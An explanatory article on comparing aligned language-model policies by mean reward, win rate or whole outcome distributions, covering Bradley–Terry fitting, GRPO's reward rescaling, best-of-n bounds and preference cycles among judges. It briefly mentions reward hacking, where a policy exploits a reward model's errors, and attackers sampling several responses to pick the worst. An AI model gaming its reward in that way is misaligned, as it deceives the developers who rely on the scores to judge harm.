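# Comparing aligned AI policies by whole outcome distributions instead of average reward or win rate

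## Policies, outcome scores, average reward and win rate

Developers align a language model by training it, beyond predicting text, to follow instructions and avoid doing harm. They produce many candidate versions of the model and often choose among them by a single number, either the average score an automatic grader gives a candidate's responses or the share of head-to-head comparisons the candidate wins. In *Lecture 12* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert observes that developers base every training decision on benchmark numbers, including which saved version of a model to ship.

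A single number per model doesn't show how its bad outcomes are distributed. For example, one model might score about 66.5 out of 100 on every response, while another scores 70 on 19 of every 20 responses and 0 on the other. Both average 66.5, but if a 0 means the response helped someone get hurt, the second model is much riskier to release.

Economists met this difficulty with incomes and investments, and they often compare whole distributions instead, using orderings such as first-order and second-order stochastic dominance. Some AI researchers now rank and train language models the same way. Whether this leads to better judgments than average reward or win rate depends on exactly what those two numbers measure.

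### Policies and the scores they earn

A *policy* is a model viewed as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The usual notation is π(y|x), the probability that policy π answers prompt x with response y. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Because chat assistants sample their responses, the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another time.

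A *score* is a number that a grader gives to a response. The grader may be a fixed metric, such as a check against a known answer, or a judge, usually another language model that reads the response and rates it. It may also be a *reward model*, a neural network fitted to people's preferences that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. A *cost model* measures harm in the same way, returning a higher number for a more harmful response. Higher scores are better throughout, except for costs, where lower is better.

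Developers build reward models as part of *training from human feedback*, commonly known as RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Then they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its responses earn a higher average reward.

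The bridge from choices to scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the model sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

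The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding ten units to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so preference data cannot fix a zero point, and in principle the shift could differ from prompt to prompt. Such shifts don't change the average gap between two policies on the same prompts, or the win rate. They can change whether a statement like "the worst 5% of all responses score below 10" is true, because it puts scores from different prompts on one scale. Comparing whole distributions of reward-model scores therefore assumes that the scores are comparable across prompts, which Bradley–Terry fitting alone does not guarantee.

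In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert raises the broader worry that a single reward has to capture helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, as well as the culture of the person making the comparisons. The usual justification is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, by which preferences that obey a few axioms behave as if they maximised the expected value of a single utility function. Lambert argues that human preferences in RLHF satisfy almost none of these axioms, since they drift, depend on framing and are sometimes cyclic. Lambert also thinks the field is wrong to treat costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable. The criticism applies to a distribution of reward scores as much as to their average. A win rate computed directly from human votes avoids part of it, because the votes don't have to be converted into rewards.

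### Outcome distributions and a running example

A policy's *outcome distribution* is the distribution of scores its responses receive when prompts are drawn at random from the ones it will face. Scores vary because the prompts differ and because the policy samples its responses at random. The distribution doesn't separate these two sources, so a 5% share of terrible scores could mean that every prompt carries a 5% risk of a terrible score, or that one kind of prompt, making up 5% of the total, always goes wrong.

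Three invented policies will serve as a running example.

- Policy A scores 60 every time.
- Policy B scores 70 in 95% of cases and 0 in the other 5%.
- Policy C scores 70 in 80% of cases and 0 in the other 20%.

A score of 0 means severe harm, such as giving someone working instructions for a poison they intend to use. A 60 is a dull but usable answer, and a 70 is somewhat better. Real assistants fail far less often than B or C, whose failure rates are set high to keep the arithmetic easy to check.

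There are two standard ways to write down such a distribution. The *cumulative distribution function* F(t) is the share of outcomes that score t or less. For B, it is 0 for negative t, jumps to 0.05 at a score of 0, and stays there until it jumps to 1 at a score of 70. The *quantile function* Q(p) is the smallest score t for which F(t) is at least p, so the worst share p of outcomes all score Q(p) or less. For B, Q(p) is 0 for p up to 0.05 and 70 beyond that. For C, Q(p) is 0 for p up to 0.20, and for A it is 60 for every p.

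The quantile function orders a policy's outcomes from worst to best, so severe harms are at the left end, and the share of the horizontal axis they cover is their frequency.

### Mean reward and win rate

The *mean reward* of a policy is the average of r(x, y) over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy samples. It equals the area under the quantile function between p = 0 and p = 1, so high scores can offset low ones. A's mean is 60, B's is 0.95 × 70 = 66.5, and C's is 0.80 × 70 = 56. By this measure, B ranks first, A second and C last.

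In training, developers seldom maximise the mean on its own. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the objective common to many alignment methods as

average reward − β × D(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the one from which training began. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is there because a policy that moves too far may lose abilities the reference had. Beirami and colleagues add that researchers usually compare alignment methods by plotting expected reward, or win rate, against this divergence. Each point on such a curve still reduces one policy's outcomes to a single average.

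A *win rate* compares two policies directly. For each prompt, we draw one response from each policy and count 1 if the first policy's response is preferred, 0 if the other's is, and one half for a tie. The first policy's win rate against the second is the average count over many prompts. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way and treats the response with the higher reward as the preferred one. The paper favours win rate as a training target because it matches the metrics of common benchmarks more closely and needs no reward model, as long as a person or system can judge which of two responses is better.

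Under this definition, a win by one point counts as much as a win by seventy. For example, *best-of-n* sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Beirami and colleagues show that its win rate against the reference model cannot exceed n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4. This bound is the same whether the best of four responses is slightly or vastly better than a typical one.

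In the running example, B and C each beat A whenever they avoid the harm, which is 95% of the time for B and 80% for C. If B's and C's outcomes are independent, B beats C when B scores 70 and C scores 0, which has probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. They tie when both score 70 (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76) or both score 0 (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). Counting each tie as half a win, B's win rate against C is 0.19 + 0.77/2 = 57.5%.

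With more than two policies, each has several win rates, and testers commonly reduce these to one number in one of two ways. They can measure every policy against the same rival, called the *baseline*, or they can average each policy's win rates over all its rivals in a pool to get its *mean win rate*. For a pool of A, B and C, the numbers are as follows:

| Policy | Mean reward | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Mean win rate |
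|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | – | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| B | 66.5 | 95% | – | 57.5% | 76.25% |
| C | 56 | 80% | 42.5% | – | 61.25% |

B ranks first on both mean reward and mean win rate, but A and C swap places. C's mean reward is four points lower than A's, yet C wins four out of five comparisons against A and has a mean win rate almost five times as high. The win-rate ranking stays the same when A is the fixed baseline, with B scoring 95%, C scoring 80%, and A scoring 50% against itself.

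The example assumes that the policies' scores are independent, but real policies tend to fail on the same hard prompts. This doesn't affect the result here, because B and C have the same two possible scores and, with ties counting one half, any overlap between their failures cancels out of the win rate. With three or more possible scores, overlap can change the win rate considerably. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of prompt, on which one policy scores 2, 3 and 1 and another scores 1, 2 and 3. Their outcome distributions and means are identical, but the first policy wins on two of the three kinds of prompt. A win rate on shared prompts can therefore reflect differences on individual prompts that the two separate distributions leave out. This is an advantage of win rates, at least for anyone who cares which prompts a policy handles well.

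### What leaderboards report

All of these numbers are in use. Benchmarks with checkable answers usually report the share of problems solved, which is the mean of scores that are each 0 or 1. Recent tables from HELM, a family of leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), also lead with mean scores. *HELM Arabic* (2025) combines seven Arabic-language benchmarks into one mean. One of them, AraTrust, tests safety. If the benchmarks are weighted equally, a seven-point drop on AraTrust lowers a model's mean by one point, and a seven-point gain on any other benchmark cancels that drop. On the long-context leaderboard that CRFM published three months earlier, the top model has a mean of 0.588, with task scores ranging from 0.174 to 0.97.

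The early leaderboards of Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* used a mean win rate, based on how often a model outscored the other models in the pool on each test scenario. A model's win rate changes whenever someone adds or removes a rival, even though the model itself hasn't changed. CRFM moved the HELM software into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, so the next change of method may not come from HELM.

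Win rates against a fixed baseline are used mostly in automated tests of open-ended chat, such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges pairs of responses. Developers still run these tests, which date from the early years of chat assistants, though much of the attention at the frontier has since moved to long professional tasks. Lambert reports that during the development of Olmo 3, a 2025 open model, AlpacaEval scores from repeated runs on unchanged models had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, among the noisiest results in the evaluation suite.

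The best-known ranking from human votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then reveals the names. According to its *FAQ*, Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that underlies reward models, but with one rating for each policy instead of one reward for each response. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena doesn't simply average each model's wins because an average ignores how strong the model's opponents were, and is fair only if every model is compared with every other. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the leaderboards, finds the ratings that best fit all the votes.

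Most of the procedure's details are meant to make that one rating trustworthy. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy document of April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears, and the calculation reweights votes because Arena shows new and leading models more often than others. Arena sorts models by rating alone and shows beside each rank the best and worst rank the model could hold, given the statistical uncertainty. This uncertainty can affect rankings. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names in March 2025, the copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. They also list the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, including that if model A beats model B and B beats model C, then A will beat C. Real pairwise results can violate this assumption by forming a cycle, in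 which C beats A.

A rating of this kind would still rank policy A last. Suppose voters always choose the higher-scoring response, split evenly on ties, and see each pair of policies equally often. With A's rating set at 0, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry ratings are about 1.72 for C and 2.22 for B. These ratings fit imperfectly, since they imply that C beats A 85% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time, while the true figures are 80% and 57.5%. But when every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings always rank policies in the same order as mean win rates. C, which causes severe harm in one of every five responses, is therefore rated only half a unit below B and far above A, the only policy that never causes severe harm.

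## Why win rates can hide severe harms

Policy C has a higher win rate than policy A because each comparison records only which response is better, not by how much, so four slightly better answers outweigh one set of poison instructions.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a similar example with three prompts. One model corrects a critical medical error, which is worth 100 units to the developer. The other model does slightly better on the other two prompts, which is worth 0.2 units each, so it wins two of the three comparisons.

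### Win rate as an average of ranks

We can work out exactly what a win rate keeps from the scores. Fix a prompt, and let Y be the score of the policy's response and Z the score of the baseline's. The two models sample separately, so Y and Z are independent. Now give every possible score t a rank:

G(t) = P(Z < t) + ½ P(Z = t).

This is the share of the baseline's responses that a score of t would beat, with ties counting one half. If the policy happens to score t, its chance of winning is therefore G(t). Averaging over all the scores the policy might get gives

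win rate = E[G(Y)].

So a win rate is also a mean, but of ranks in the baseline's distribution instead of scores. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this rank the *calibrated reward* in *InfAlign*. They compute it separately for each prompt, and averaging over prompts gives the overall win rate.

In the running example, the ranks are as follows:

| Baseline | Rank of a 0 | Rank of a 60 | Rank of a 70 |
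|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

B's win rate against C is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 57.5%, the same figure as before.

No rank can be lower than 0, which limits how much a disaster can reduce the win rate. Against baseline A, a score of 59 already has rank 0, so a score of 0 or minus one million reduces the win rate no further. Rare disasters therefore have little effect. If one response in a thousand goes from the top rank to the bottom, the win rate falls by 0.1 percentage points, less than a tenth of the run-to-run noise that Lambert reported for AlpacaEval.

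A high win rate limits how often a policy does worse than the baseline, but not how much worse. If a share ε of its responses score below everything the baseline would produce on the same prompt, its win rate cannot exceed 1 − ε, so with a 95% win rate, at most 5% of its responses can score that low.

Ranks have an advantage over raw scores. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the calibrated reward stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the reward, so ranks don't depend on the zero point that Bradley–Terry fitting leaves open for each prompt. The researchers also find that training on ranks reduces reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. But a change that turns every 0 into minus one million and leaves 60 and 70 alone is also strictly increasing, so the property that makes ranks insensitive to arbitrary scales also makes them insensitive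 to severity.

They also show that, if no two responses tie, the baseline's own ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any baseline and any reward. So a baseline whose worst 1% of answers are dull has the same distribution of ranks as one whose worst 1% are lethal. The even spread also explains the limit of n/(n + 1) that Beirami and colleagues proved for best-of-n sampling, because that is the average of the highest of n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

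Ordinary win rate is also a poor training target when an attacker can request N responses and use the worst. For N = 4, Balashankar and colleagues replace a response's rank u, which runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with −exp(−10u). This transformation puts far more weight on low-ranked responses: moving a response from rank 0 to 0.5 gains about 0.993, while moving it from 0.5 to 1 gains only 0.007. On a harmlessness dataset, training with transformations of this kind improved win rates under such attacks by up to 5% over the best earlier method. But no response can score below −1, so the transformation penalizes a disastrous response no more than any other response at the bottom.

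### When training favours the worse action

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, shows that training on comparisons can make a policy worse on average. In Yu's example, a safe action always yields a reward of 0, while a risky action yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky action beats the safe one 90% of the time, but its mean reward is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1.

Yu's method samples a group of attempts, credits each with its average result against the others (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and makes actions with positive credit more likely. Suppose the policy currently takes the risky action with probability q. The risky action beats the safe one 90% of the time and loses 10% of the time, so its average result against the safe action is 0.8. Attempts that take the same action are evenly matched, so the risky action's expected credit is 0.8(1 − q) and the safe action's is −0.8q.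 The risky action's credit is higher at every q between 0 and 1, so training pushes the policy towards taking it every time, and would do so even if the −20 were −20,000.

The example depends on chance. Yu proves that when each action has a fixed reward, only policies that choose a best action are stable under this training. A language model that could learn the best response to every prompt separately would then face no conflict between win rate and mean reward. The conflict arises when the same action can turn out well or badly, as with a command that usually works but occasionally deletes a user's files, or when improving the response to one prompt worsens the response to another. Whitfill and Slocum observed such trade-offs between prompts while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. The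 loss fell overall but rose on 27% of the validation prompts. When two finished policies are compared, win rate and mean reward can conflict without either condition, as A and C show.

Even a training method that receives the full rewards can make the same mistake. Yu tested several methods on a *bandit* task, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, that give random rewards. One of the five arms won 90% of comparisons but had a lower mean reward than another. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, settled on that arm in all 20 runs. A version that didn't rescale the rewards chose the highest-mean arm in all 20.

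The cause is the way GRPO rescales rewards. It samples a group of G responses to one prompt and credits response i with

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that in a group of two, the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are, so GRPO reduces to pairwise comparison. Larger groups keep some information about magnitude, but a single very bad reward also increases the standard deviation by which GRPO divides that reward's distance from the group mean. If one response in a group of G scores d below the others, which are all tied, the standard deviation is d√(G − 1)/G. The d then cancels, and the bad response's credit is −√(G − 1). In a group of eight, the credit is −2.65 whether the shortfall is 1 or 1,000.

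Yu's two actions show how this reverses the direction of training. For a group of four safe and four risky attempts, the table gives the total credit that the risky attempts receive.

| Risky attempts yielding −20 | Probability | Credit after subtracting the mean | Credit after also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| 1 | 29.2% | −8.5 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 4.9% | −19.0 | −2.2 |
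| 3 | 0.4% | −29.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 0.01% | −40.0 | −4.0 |
| Average | | −2.2 | +2.1 |

When nothing goes wrong, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the credit. One disaster raises the standard deviation to about 6.8, which shrinks the penalty from 8.5 to 1.3. The risky action therefore gains credit on average.

Larger groups weaken this effect. Vojnovic and Yun show that as the group grows, the standard deviation approaches a constant, and GRPO again favours the response with the higher mean on that prompt. But if a failure happens once in 10,000 responses, a group would need many thousands of responses to reliably include it. The constant also differs between prompts, so those whose rewards vary most get the least weight.

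Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found evidence of the same bias in a language model. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the probability that altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. With standard GRPO, the model became very overconfident, and its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.29 on average. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the gap was 0.04. As the model grew confident, rewards varied most when the unexpected outcome occurred, so the division reduced the weight of the cases that punished overconfidence.

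*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes removing the division as a source of bias, and *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, also omits it. But the division can be useful. When Yu multiplied all rewards in a bandit task by 1,000, standard GRPO still found the best arm in all 20 runs, while the version without the division found it in 14.

### What the mean hides

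The mean can also hide severe harm, since it ranks policy B first despite B's 5% rate of severe harm. But the mean depends on how bad the harm is. If severe harm scores s instead of 0, B's mean is 66.5 + 0.05s, which falls below A's mean of 60 once s is less than −130. B's win rate against A stays at 95% however low s is. A developer who thinks poison instructions are that much worse than a dull answer can score them below −130, and the mean will then rank A above B.

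This helps only if the scores reflect severity, and scores from a reward model fitted to comparisons may not. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous misinformation. Bradley–Terry fitting estimates the gap between two responses from how often people choose each one, so it treats the two improvements as equally important.

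More data would hardly help, because under the Bradley–Terry model people choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons when the reward gap is 10, and about once in 485 million when it is 20. Chains of comparisons between more closely matched responses could in principle distinguish the two gaps, but Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets usually contain just one comparison for each pair of responses. The mean of rewards learned from such data can therefore hide severity almost as badly as a win rate.

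### The case for win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that win rate is nevertheless the right way to evaluate a policy from preference data. They consider any evaluation φ that takes a policy, a baseline, a distribution of prompts, and the probabilities that judges prefer one response to another, and returns a number. They require φ to meet two conditions.

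- *Preference-consistency*: if there is only one prompt x, the policy always answers y and the baseline always answers y₀, then φ = h(P(y ≻ y₀ | x)) for some strictly increasing function h. Otherwise, a policy that gave only dispreferred answers could get a high value.
- *Prevalence-consistency*: if a policy follows π₁ with probability a and π₂ with probability 1 − a, its value is aφ(π₁) + (1 − a)φ(π₂). The same holds for mixtures of prompts and of baselines. Each response then counts in proportion to how often the model gives it.

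They prove that φ meets both conditions if and only if

φ = E[h(P(y ≻ y₀ | x))],

where the average runs over prompts, the policy's responses and the baseline's responses. They call this an *h-win rate*. The reason is that any evaluation is a mixture of simple cases, each with one prompt and one response from each side. The second condition makes φ the average of its values in these cases, and the first condition determines each value.

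Setting h(p) = p gives the ordinary win rate, and h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) gives the policy's mean reward minus the baseline's if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The result therefore supports mean reward as well as win rate. It excludes measures such as how accurately a model ranks stored pairs of responses, because the model might rarely produce those responses itself.

This is a good argument about how to summarise comparisons, but Zhang and Ranganath explicitly limit it to evaluation "based on preference data alone". It doesn't show that such data are enough to judge harm. Changing h doesn't solve this, because h depends only on the probability of a preference. If every judge prefers A's 60 both to a 59 and to a 0, both losses are worth h(0), so any h that penalises the 0 severely penalises the 59 just as much.

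The second condition also rules out measures that look only at a policy's worst outcomes. For example, the worst 5% of scores average 60 for A and 0 for C. A policy that follows A half the time and C the other half scores 0 on 10% of its responses, so its worst 5% average 0, but the condition requires 30. Someone who thinks rare disasters deserve extra weight would reject this condition, which resembles a contested axiom of expected-utility theory.

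Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone aren't always enough to identify the better model. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt, and another more about the second. They agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they record identical comparisons. Any method that uses only these comparisons must pick the same model for both developers, so its choice will be wrong for one of them.

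Disagreement among users adds a further loss. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose by a Bradley–Terry model, in which a higher β means that choices follow utilities more sharply. If each user makes one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which the best possible average utility is at least about β/2 times what the method achieves, however many users take part. For β = 5, the exact bound is about 2.5. If there were a single user who could repeat every comparison many times, that user's utilities could be inferred from the choice frequencies and the loss would disappear. They also note that their results are relevant to leaderboards like Arena, whose voters have different tastes.

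One remedy is to ask people how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to replace one response with another, and adapted DPO to use the amounts. In one test, the two models differed on only three prompts, so people could say which model they preferred overall. The adapted method favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the adapted method favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%.

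These results show that the amounts people say they would pay carry useful information, but most of the evidence comes from ordinary errors. The paper's example of a high payment concerns a reply that failed to answer a question about data structures. It is less clear how much people would say they'd pay to avoid a rare catastrophe, or whether their answers would be meaningful. The adapted method also maximises a mean, so its success is evidence for using better scores but not for replacing averages.

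Asking judges for scores instead of rankings can also make their judgments less reliable. When Yu had two language models judge simulated moon landings, the models' rankings agreed with the true rewards on 64% and 66% of pairs, while their scores from 0 to 10 agreed on only 57% and 55%. But when only one of the two landers had crashed, both judges ranked the pair correctly essentially every time. A judge may therefore be able to flag severe failures reliably even if it cannot score ordinary responses well.

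## Cycles in pairwise win rates

Win rates among three or more policies can form a *cycle*, in which each policy beats the next and the last beats the first. Head-to-head results then don't identify a best policy.

Cycles have two sources. A perfectly consistent judge can produce one if the policies' scores vary in certain ways, and a group of judges can produce one if their combined preferences are circular. Comparing outcome distributions helps only with the first source, so its usefulness in real evaluations depends on which source causes the cycles.

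### Cycles with a consistent judge

Suppose three policies each have three possible scores, all equally likely.

- Policy P scores 2, 4 or 9.
- Policy Q scores 1, 6 or 8.
- Policy R scores 3, 5 or 7.

These numbers are the faces of three dice in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hązła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018). Each policy has a mean score of 5. If the policies' scores are independent, P and Q have nine equally likely pairs of scores, and P wins in five of them. P's 9 beats all three of Q's scores, and its 2 and 4 each beat Q's 1. Q also beats R in five of nine pairs, as R does P. This cycle occurs even though the judge always prefers the higher score.

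The choice of baseline then settles the ranking:

| Baseline | P's win rate | Q's win rate | R's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 44.4% | 55.6% | R, P, Q |
| Q | 55.6% | 50% | 44.4% | P, Q, R |
| R | 44.4% | 55.6% | 50% | Q, R, P |

Whoever picks the baseline picks the winner. Mean win rate doesn't separate the policies either, since each averages 50% against the other two.

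Pairwise win rates can form cycles because a win rate is an average of ranks, and the ranks depend on the baseline. A score of 5 has rank 2/3 against P, because it beats P's scores of 2 and 4, but rank 1/3 against Q, because it beats only Q's score of 1. If every comparison used the same ranks, each policy would have a single average, and ordering the policies by that average would rule out cycles.

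Stanisław Trybuła proved in 1961 that if three scores are independent, the three win probabilities in such a cycle can all reach (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, but cannot all exceed it. Policy A from the running example, which always scores 60, can be part of a cycle that reaches this limit. Let policy U score 70 with probability 0.618 and 0 otherwise, and let policy V score 50 with probability 0.618 and 80 otherwise. U beats A whenever U scores 70, and A beats V whenever V scores 50. V beats U if V scores 80, which has probability 0.382, or if V scores 50 and U scores 0, which has probability 0.618 × 0.382 = 0.236. These add up to 0.618. All three policies therefore have the same head-to-head record, although U causes severe harm in 38% of its responses and the other two never do.

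Trybuła's limit assumes independence, which fails when policies answer the same prompts and the same prompts are hard for all of them. An earlier example had three equally common kinds of prompt, on which one policy scores 2, 3 and 1 and another scores 1, 2 and 3. Adding a policy that scores 3, 1 and 2 creates a cycle in which each policy beats the next with a win rate of 2/3, even though all three have the same outcome distribution. The three win rates in such a cycle can't all exceed 2/3, because if we take one response from each policy, at most two of the three can beat the next policy's response.

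The gap between 0.618 and 2/3 allows a rough check on how the judge works. If three policies answer a single prompt many times, their samples are independent, so random variation in scores can't produce a cycle in which every win rate is clearly above 61.8%. If such a cycle appears, the judge must be doing something other than comparing one score with another.

All these examples are hand-made. To find out how often cycles arise by chance, mathematicians have studied dice with random numbers on many faces. Hązła and colleagues review the case in which each face is a random whole number from 1 to n and all dice have the same total. The Polymath project, an open online collaboration, proved that the chance of a cycle among three such dice approaches 1/4 as n grows. This is the highest possible chance for dice drawn independently from one population, and it is the same as if three coin tosses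 decided the three matches.

But Hązła and colleagues prove that the chance of a cycle goes to zero if the faces come from almost any other continuous distribution, again with equal totals. It also goes to zero if the totals don't have to be equal. A die with many random faces has nearly the same distribution as the population its faces came from, so all the dice have nearly the same ranks, and the die with the higher average rank wins. The uniform case is different because a face's rank is proportional to its number, so dice with equal totals also have equal average ranks, and average rank can't put them in order.

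This suggests that cycles of the first kind should mostly occur among policies that are almost tied, provided that the policies have similar outcome distributions, as random dice with many faces do. The distributions of A, U and V differ, and they form a strong cycle although their means are 60, 43 and 61. The dice results therefore don't rule out cycles when a developer is choosing between a predictable policy and a risky one.

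### Cycles among the judges

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found that sensible voters can produce a cycle by majority vote. Suppose three people rank three responses to one prompt:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
| 2 | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| 3 | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |

Two of the three people prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with three kinds of prompt, with people in place of prompts, but each response now has a different place in each person's ranking instead of a single score. Each person's preferences are consistent, and nothing in the example is random.

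Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, say that a reward model r captures majority preference if r(y) > r(y′) whenever more than half of people prefer y to y′. This is a much weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry formula, because only the order of the rewards has to be right. They prove that, if no two responses tie, such a reward model exists exactly when the responses contain no cycle. In a cycle, each response would need a higher reward than the next, so the first would need a higher reward than itself. If there is no cycle, one response beats all the others, so we can give it the highest reward, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

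It is enough to check for cycles of three. In a cycle of four, response A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way until three responses remain.

Liu and colleagues then argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. In their model, each response i has a positive weight λᵢ, and each labeller builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with chances proportional to the weights of those still left. With n responses and a fixed number of labellers, at least three, the probability of a cycle in the majority preferences is at least

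1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of labellers and the range of the weights, but not on n. The probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as responses multiply.

The labellers' rankings are independent random draws, and a labeller prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λᵢ as the reward, so a reward model describes the population of possible labellers perfectly. If the weights λᵢ are unequal, the population's majority preferences contain no cycle. Cycles appear because a small panel's majority often differs from the population's when two responses have similar weights.

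For three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, a larger panel makes cycles much rarer. Three labellers drawn from the model produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, while 101 labellers produce one less than once in a million panels. The theorem instead keeps the panel size fixed and lets the number of responses grow without limit. Because the weights stay within a fixed range, more and more responses must then be nearly tied, and each near-tie is another chance for the panel to get the order wrong.

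If all the weights are equal, an assumption voting theorists call *impartial culture*, a larger panel doesn't help. Hązła and colleagues report that, under this assumption and with a very large number of voters, the chance that no option beats all the others is about 9% for three options, 49% for ten and 75% for 27. But equal weights mean that people on the whole have no preference between any two responses, which poorly describes a choice between a safe answer and a dangerous one.

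The theorem also concerns whether any cycle exists. A thousand responses contain about 166 million sets of three, and a single cycle, even among near-ties, rules out a perfect reward model. An imperfect one might still get nearly every important comparison right. Liu and colleagues leave the size of the error open and note that labellers typically rank only a few responses.

Real populations may still have cycles, because people with different values may rank responses in systematically different ways, as Condorcet's three voters do. When Liu and colleagues chose the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the choices gave a cycle in the population itself. But there is no reason to think that real shares are spread out so evenly, so finding out how common such cycles are requires data from real populations.

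### How often cycles appear in practice

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, using 20 models and two OpenAI judges from 2023. They showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results, because language models often favour a response for its position. For each of four sets of three models, the table gives the share of prompts on which the judge's verdicts violated transitivity.

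| Models compared, from strongest to weakest | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two clear gaps | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| A clear gap, then a near-tie | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| A near-tie, then a clear gap | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Two near-ties | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that chose at random in each comparison would produce a cycle on 25% of prompts, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were not far from random. On more than 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the two responses changed at least one of its three verdicts.

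The judge causes these cycles. AlpacaEval stores one response per model for each prompt, so the responses didn't vary between comparisons, and a judge that gave each response a fixed score could not have produced a cycle. Position bias explains many of the cycles, but Xu and colleagues still found some with GPT-4-Turbo on prompts where the order of the responses didn't affect its judgments. They suggest that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs when the responses are about equally good. Prompting the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and giving it a checklist of criteria reduced cycles only slightly.

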